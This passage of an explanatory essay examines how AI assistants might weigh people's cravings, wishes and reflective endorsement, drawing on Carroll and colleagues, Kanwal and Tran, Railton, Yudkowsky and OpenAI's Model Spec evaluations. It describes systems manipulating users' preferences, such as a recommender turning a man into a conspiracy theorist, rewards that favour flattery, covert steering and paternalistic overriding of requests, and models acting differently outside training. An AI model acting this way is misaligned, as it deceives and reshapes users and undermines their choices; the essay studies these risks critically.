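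The craving could instead count only as a penalty for resisting. If we remove the 20 points for eating but keep the −20 for resisting, the totals become −5 for eating, −15 for resisting and 5 for never seeing the sugar. The assistant no longer gains by tempting Bob. Once he has seen the sugar, though, eating still scores higher than resisting unless the penalty is below 10. And if that penalty represents discomfort, it belongs in the liking score, where Nandi's team gave resisting a 0.

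Ignoring a craving altogether would be a mistake, because it can reflect a real need, as it did in the sodium-deficient rats. If Bob's diet is too strict, his craving may be an early sign of that. An assistant could treat a strong craving as a reason to check whether the diet still makes sense, without adding points for giving in. Heathwood would go further and count satisfying a felt craving as a benefit.

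### Who chooses the rule

Nandi's team think the right way to combine the scores depends on the situation. They suggest asking people how they want their own conflicts settled, giving more weight to the scores that engineers can measure most accurately, or testing a rule where mistakes would do little harm. They also suggest fitting the rule to a more complete measure, such as satisfaction in hindsight.

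This flexibility risks bringing back the problem the scheme was meant to solve. With a weighted sum, eating beats never seeing the sugar unless approval has more than about 1.7 times the weight of each of the other scores. If engineers fit that weight to Bob's choices, the rule will learn to favour eating whenever he gives in. If they ask him what the weight should be, approval decides, and the other two scores matter only as far as he approves of them. If they use his satisfaction in hindsight, remembered utility decides. A rule that can also vary freely between situations could justify almost any decision, much as a flexible account of someone's mistakes can fit any values to their behaviour.

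For Bob, never seeing the sugar scores the same as resisting it on liking and approving, and higher on wanting. Any weighted sum of the three scores with positive weights therefore ranks never seeing the sugar above resisting it. This ranking holds under any rescaling that keeps each score's order, so it does not depend on how the engineers compare pleasure with approval.

### Changing the situation

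An assistant can often use this to avoid the conflict. If it keeps sugar out of sight, Bob sticks to his diet without a struggle, and nobody has to decide how much weight to give his craving. He loses the small pleasure of the sugar, but by his own scores he approves of the result. The same approach could help the woman with the video app if her phone left notifications off after eleven.

However, his approval score covers only the state of the kitchen, not how it came about. Bob might be glad to see no sugar and furious to learn that the assistant had been hiding it. Asking him in advance would solve this, and most people in Allcott's phone experiment chose to limit themselves when given the chance. But removing sugar from the kitchen won't prevent every craving. Some begin with a memory or a bad day, and others with the food at a friend's birthday party, which the assistant cannot clear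 away. In those cases it still has to decide whether to encourage Bob to resist.

The AI could also treat disagreement between the scores as a warning. Nandi's team suggest that it could then ask the person to confirm what they want or help them think it through. This may be the best use of the scheme, because detecting a conflict takes much less precision than weighing the signals against each other. This check would not catch every error, because all three signals might agree for someone like the Claude users who went on believing in conspiracies.

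### Systems that combine signals

Nandi's team recommended a small trial with questionnaires as the next step. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that the team had not tested its rules on real problems. He knew of no work that resolved conflicts between what people say and what they do, though he was optimistic about the idea.

In the same month as the proposal, a team from DeepMind and OpenAI published a system that learned to play Atari games from recordings of people playing and from people's comparisons of short clips. Good recordings helped a great deal, but poor ones did harm because the system treated the players as skilled, and the recordings overrode the more accurate comparisons. This problem was simpler than Bob's because both signals were evidence about the same goal of playing well, whereas Bob's scores could conflict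 even if they were all accurate.

Later commercial systems also mix signals, as in ChatGPT's training and in feeds that use predicted survey answers. Neither separately tracks what each user likes, wants and approves of. The GPT-4o update suggests that adding a new signal can easily upset the balance of such a mix.

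## Training AI on what people would endorse on reflection

Designers who don't want to weigh a person's cravings against her principles could build a system that serves only what she endorses on reflection. They would still have to decide whether to go by what she says at a calm moment, what she affirms afterwards, or what she would want if she were better informed.

These can give three different answers. Suppose the woman with the video app asks her phone, one Sunday afternoon, to lock the app at eleven every night. Six months later she is glad she had the lock on weeknights, but wishes she had left the app unlocked on weekends, when she used to swap clips with friends. Suppose too that her tiredness came mostly from evening coffee. If she had known this, she would have given up the coffee and kept watching the videos.

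### What people say at a calm moment

A calm statement is fairly easy to collect, and the system's later behavior cannot have influenced it. But people change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot tell from her message whether she is giving in to a craving, in which case it should probably refuse, or has thought it over and decided that her old rule was too strict.

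A system that always serves a person's initial preferences can keep him from outgrowing them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If engineers train the chatbot on what he approves of at the start, it may encourage those patterns even though he would eventually have questioned them. Asking him again later may not help, because months of encouragement from the chatbot could have shaped his new answers.

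Serving someone's initial preferences can also turn them into a person who rejects those preferences. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet. If his original ambition is the standard, the assistant should keep him writing however miserable he gets.

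The woman's request about her phone is much safer than the poet's ambition because it takes effect the same evening, she already knows what a night without videos is like, and she can withdraw it.

### What people affirm afterwards

Hindsight ratings worked well for shopping advice. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, apply a similar idea to months or years of using an AI system. They regard preferences as layered, from passing urges through practical goals to a person's identity and values, and as changing partly because of the technology people use. Their condition for what they call reflective endorsement is

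D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, and D is how dissatisfied she is with τ when she judges it by those preferences. D is high if she thinks a readily available alternative would have been better. The course of events is acceptable if D is below the tolerance ε.

Suppose the woman scores her dissatisfaction from 0 to 10 and the tolerance is 3. After a month she misses the videos and gives the lock a 5, so it fails. After six months she gives it a 1, so it passes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on when she scores the lock. They use a fixed date for simplicity and suggest that a later version could require endorsement over a longer period.

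A more serious problem is that a system could pass by changing the person until she approves. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can show a man conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who does. At each step, showing him this material is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. If showing him nothing is worth 0, three steps give these totals:

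| Preferences used to judge the three steps | Show him conspiracy theories | Show him none |
|---|---|---|
| His original preferences | −300 | 0 |
| His preferences at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| His final preferences | 300 | 0 |

The man he becomes is fully satisfied, so D is 0 and the recommender passes at any tolerance above zero. His satisfaction is sincere, and he would give the same answer if asked more carefully or after another year.

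Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems have similar incentives. Recommenders that learn to maximise engagement over time resemble the second row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chat assistant on ratings of finished answers resembles the third, because the answer can influence the rater before they rate it. The comparison is loose, since a single answer changes most people far less than the conspiracy theories change the man, but it explains why both kinds of training can reward flattery.

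Even without manipulation, people can later judge a choice too favorably. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. Someone may approve of an AI's plan partly because she has spent a year on it.

### Limits on influence

Besides requiring endorsement, Kanwal and Tran would forbid a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences, which would rule out most conspiracy theories. A third condition limits how far the system can move the person's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, such as not using the system. For a tutoring system, the baseline could be a human tutor.

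If we score the man's attitude to conspiracy theories from −100 to 100, the recommender moves him from one end to the other at the first step. He is 200 points from the baseline after each of the three steps. Kanwal and Tran add these distances to get 600 and compare the total with an allowance. Any sensible allowance would exclude this recommender.

Their other limit on influence is meant to restrict how fast preferences change, but the formula caps the distance from the baseline at every moment. With a cap of 10 points, a system could move someone 10 points overnight, while a teacher who moved a student by one point a month would break the rule in the eleventh month. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap how much the distance grows from one step to the next.

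The formula also compares averages. If a system had an even chance of pushing someone 50 points in either direction, her expected preferences would not change and the system would pass. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would fix this.

Both faults are easy to fix, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran accept that "no intervention" is a poor baseline for people whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because it may leave them worse off. They present the framework as a sketch, without experiments, and do not settle how to measure dissatisfaction or where to set the tolerances.

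Engineers could instead try to remove the incentive to manipulate, for example by making the system plan less far ahead. In the conspiracy example, a recommender that counts the man's preferences at each step loses 100 at first and comes out ahead only at the third step, so if it plans two steps ahead, it gains nothing by manipulating him. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the long-run average reward afterward is higher than the best available without it. For example, if a change reduces reward by 100 once and then adds 1 a day, any system that plans more than about 100 days ahead gains by causing it.

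Planning only a short way ahead creates other problems. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. And if the man's final preferences are the standard, even a recommender that plans a single step is rewarded for converting him.

The most cautious objective that Carroll and colleagues consider lets a system act only if every version of the person that could result would rate its behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. An assistant could suggest a healthy dish that both the careful Alice and the burger-loving Alice would enjoy. But the recommender could never show the man conspiracy theories, because his original self would object. If he already believed them, it could not talk him out of them either, because he would object to that. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude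 that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use.

They also point out that the numbers can be the same for manipulation and for help. Suppose we replace the conspiracy theories with running. A man hates his first run, comes to love the sport and is glad that his assistant pushed him. The table would be identical, but many people would approve of the result. As with the migraine and the drug cue, we judge the two cases differently because of what we already believe about them.

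### What people would want if better informed

Judging by what a person would want if she knew more seems to avoid manipulation, because a manipulated person usually lacks some relevant fact. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and fully rational version of her would want her actual self to want. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser theory. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

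The adviser chooses for Lonnie as Lonnie actually is. Being fully informed, the adviser has no use for a guidebook himself, but he would still want Lonnie to carry one because Lonnie doesn't know everything the adviser knows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed a similar idea in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent AI. He began with someone who asks for box A because they believe it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Helping them means giving them box B. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, extends this to everyone. The AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. "Coherent" means the AI would act where these predicted wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

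David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. To compare the lives someone could lead, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives depend on not knowing the others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has never experienced any other way of living. An adviser who remembers a hundred other lives cannot know what that is like. The adviser could live each life in turn and forget it before the next, but he would have to recall them all at the end, and nothing guarantees that he would then judge them as he did while living them. Sobel added that an adviser with such knowledge might see an ordinary life as we would see life with severe brain damage, and even conclude that his actual self would be better off dead.

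Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the adviser's wishes may have no authority over the person he advises. Appreciating very different lives requires different traits, so an adviser who could appreciate them all might have a character quite unlike that person's. The person could reasonably ask why this stranger's preferences should determine what is good for her.

These objections are strongest against full information. An assistant helping with a bedtime doesn't need to compare whole lives. It can correct one belief, about the coffee, and the woman is still recognisably herself once she knows. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier research on students, whose preferences about education changed when they learned that some of their beliefs were wrong. An assistant can likewise tell people the fact and see what they want then, which leaves the decision with them.

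This reply makes the theory less ambitious, because someone still has to decide which facts are relevant. An assistant could tell the woman about the coffee or how many of her friends use the app, and the two facts might sway her in opposite directions.

Yudkowsky's proposal includes a partial answer to Rosati, since the AI would extrapolate people's wishes as they would want it to. A person who had approved of the method would have some reason to accept the result. But her approval now would be another statement made in a calm moment, and approval from her improved self would leave open why that self should have authority over her.

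Carroll and colleagues treat coherent extrapolated volition as one case of choosing a single set of preferences and judging everything by it. They have no objection if the choice is right, but making it requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the data. An AI that serves the right preferences could still change a person in ways she would later consider worse, as happened with the poet. Nobody could check the AI's prediction of what an improved version of her would want, because that version will never exist.

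### Asking people for considered values

In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tested a method for helping people reflect, called moral graph elicitation, on a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot asked each participant how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion, and helped them describe the value behind their answer. Participants then compared values and judged whether someone who moved from one to another would have become wiser. About 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well, and about the same share thought the result was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest.

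These figures are encouraging for such a divisive subject. But they measure what people thought of the process, so they don't show whether participants would give the same values a year later, or whether an assistant trained on those values would give advice that people stand by.

The method also influences the values it records, as any method does. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are the same. People's preferences also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. A chatbot that helps someone put her values into words could easily suggest values she didn't have before.

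We can test whether an interview's wording affects people's answers by interviewing similar groups with different wordings. If the groups arrive at the same values, the wording probably had little effect. If they don't, designers should treat the results as tentative.

### What companies write and what they test

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. The assistant should keep long-term goals in mind without pursuing them on its own initiative. For example, if a user has trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague itself.

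OpenAI also wants the assistant to assume that users have a weak preference for truth, kindness, self-actualisation and human flourishing, unless there is evidence otherwise. This is a modest guess about what people endorse, and users' instructions override it.

OpenAI forbids its assistant to pursue revenue for the company. If a user who is short of money asks about paying for ChatGPT, for example, the assistant should say that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a further commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". The woman in bed would probably agree that her last hour of videos was non-beneficial. But a user and the company might disagree about time spent with a chatbot companion, and OpenAI doesn't specify whose view counts.

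The October 2025 version added a section called "Respect real-world ties". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if a user sees the assistant as a companion. Users can reject most of the assistant's advice, but they cannot waive this protection because it belongs to the highest level of rules. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18, and in August 2026 it clarified how the assistant should handle relationships with teenagers.

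Anthropic publishes a constitution that sets out the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Anthropic calls the document a crucial part of training but warns that Claude's answers may not always live up to it. OpenAI likewise describes its Model Spec as a target, usually written up to three months ahead of what its models do. OpenAI says models fall short because training can lag behind the document, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

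OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 84 and 87 per cent of the time.

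The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, though Guo and Wolfe note that older models were graded on rules written after their training. They also warn against reading too much into the totals, because the test doesn't weight prompts by importance or how often such situations arise. Most of the conversations are simple and everyday, and there are fewer than three per point on average. The grader is also an OpenAI model, so it could share the other models' misreadings, although the researchers checked its scoring guidelines against human judgements.

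The test's main limitation as a measure of endorsement is that it scores only answers. A model could follow every rule about reliance in a short conversation, and its users could still come to depend on it over several months. Anthropic's work on wellbeing has a similar gap. Its post about protecting users focuses on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Less flattery should help people judge advice, but it doesn't show that they endorse relying on Claude.

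Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations comes closer to measuring endorsement, because they looked for people who had acted against their own values. Their main sample dates from December 2025, before Anthropic published the new constitution. Repeating the analysis on later conversations would show whether such cases had become rarer, although other changes to the model could also explain a decline. To measure endorsement directly, a company would have to ask people some months after they use the assistant whether they approve of how they used it, and compare users of models with different training.

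### Paternalism

A system that overrides someone's current request because of what she would want on reflection risks treating her like a child. How serious this is depends on what the system does. Telling Alice that she once asked it to refuse such orders takes only a few seconds of her time. Refusing the order takes away a choice, though she asked it to do so. Quietly steering her towards salads because the system predicts that a wiser Alice would want them is much harder to defend, since she may never find out and so can't object.

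A system has the most room to override people when it is trained on what they would want if they were better informed. A user can argue with her own earlier instruction because she knows what it was, but she has no such basis for disputing a prediction about what she would want if she knew more. The system could also treat her objection as further evidence that she isn't well informed.

A delay is often a good compromise. Alice could ask the assistant to wait a day before it accepts any change to her rule. That would usually be long enough for a passing craving to fade, and she could still change the rule if she had really changed her mind. Similarly, when Allcott's phone users changed their time limits, the changes took effect the next day. A delay doesn't protect people who never set a rule, but it means the assistant doesn't have to guess whether to follow Alice's rule or her request to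 change it.

Reliance on AI is a harder case. The Decoder quotes distressed messages from the Claude study. One user asked "should I shower or eat first?" and another wrote "my brain cannot hold structure alone." A person whose illness makes planning difficult might, after careful thought, be glad of this help, as others are glad of a carer, even though most people would worry about someone who needs a chatbot to make such decisions. We can't tell from the messages alone which users would endorse their reliance.

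### What reflection can get wrong

People who plan their lives at a calm moment may give too little weight to pleasure. Khambatta's participants enjoyed the ideal-preference recommendations less. Someone who chose all her evenings this way might end up well informed but rather bored. She can endorse having fun too, but she has to remember to. Before the woman sets her limits, an assistant could remind her how much she enjoyed the first few clips.

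People may also endorse what others expect of them. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship arguing that unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and speaking up for themselves. A woman might sincerely and consistently say that her career should come second to her husband's. An AI system that took her at her word could help keep her in a role she never had a real chance to question, but one that discounted her view would be deciding for her which parts of her upbringing had distorted her preferences. It seems better to ask her what she would want under different circumstances and then let her decide.

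People can also misjudge their past and future feelings, and thinking harder doesn't necessarily correct either mistake. A record of how someone felt at the time may therefore be better evidence about her feelings than her considered opinion. She could look at that record while she reflects.

Reflection also takes time. Clicking on a video takes no extra time, but an interview about a user's values might take 15 minutes, and she won't sit through one for every video. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should rise with a system's influence. A route planner can rely on which roads people choose, but an AI companion that someone talks to every night should meet a higher standard.

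Finally, careful reflection doesn't always lead people to agree. Two parents might think for months about how much their son should use a chatbot and still disagree. Yudkowsky's AI would hold back in such a case, but if the family shares an assistant, holding back also has consequences, because the boy is using it in the meantime.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think that preferences are the wrong target, even when people have considered them carefully. They argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, and that everyone a system affects should help agree on those norms. In their view, a narrow tool should meet the standards of its task, while a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

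Human professionals already let their role limit which requests they grant. A patient with a cold may demand antibiotics, which don't work against viruses, and a good doctor refuses without first calculating what an ideally informed version of the patient would want. OpenAI's Model Spec contains a similar case, in which a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives only hints. When a pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the assistant should take his wish into account but keep giving hints, as its role requires.

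Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several reasons for preferring norms. People build their preferences out of reasons and values, so a score for each outcome leaves out why someone prefers it. Some values may not be comparable on a single scale, as when a person cannot say how much of her career she would give up for a friendship. Preferences also change over time and differ between settings, so it is unclear what serving them would mean. When engineers pool many people's ratings, they can mistake a judgement about one standard, such as whether an answer is honest, for an overall preference for that answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present these arguments briefly and do not claim that any of them is decisive.

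This approach handles the case of the man and the conspiracy theories well. A norm against manipulating users forbids the first step, whatever he thinks afterwards, so nobody has to choose between his original and final preferences. People would still have to agree on what counts as manipulation, but they have long experience of doing so for advertisers, teachers and doctors.

It is less clear how everyone affected could agree on the norms. The Model Spec is a public set of standards for an assistant's role, which resembles what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want. OpenAI collects public comments and has changed the document in response, but its own staff approve the final version, so the process is more consultation than negotiation. A fairer process would have to ask many people what a good assistant should do, and their answers would again be statements made on reflection, open to the same doubts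 about framing and social pressure.

Norms written for most people can also suit some individuals badly. A housebound man might think hard about his situation and decide that a chatbot is the best company he can get in the evenings. A rule against encouraging emotional reliance probably protects many lonely users who would later regret their attachment, but it may deny him something he wants, enjoys and endorses. The rule could include an exception for people like him, but the assistant would then have to judge whether he had thought his wish through.
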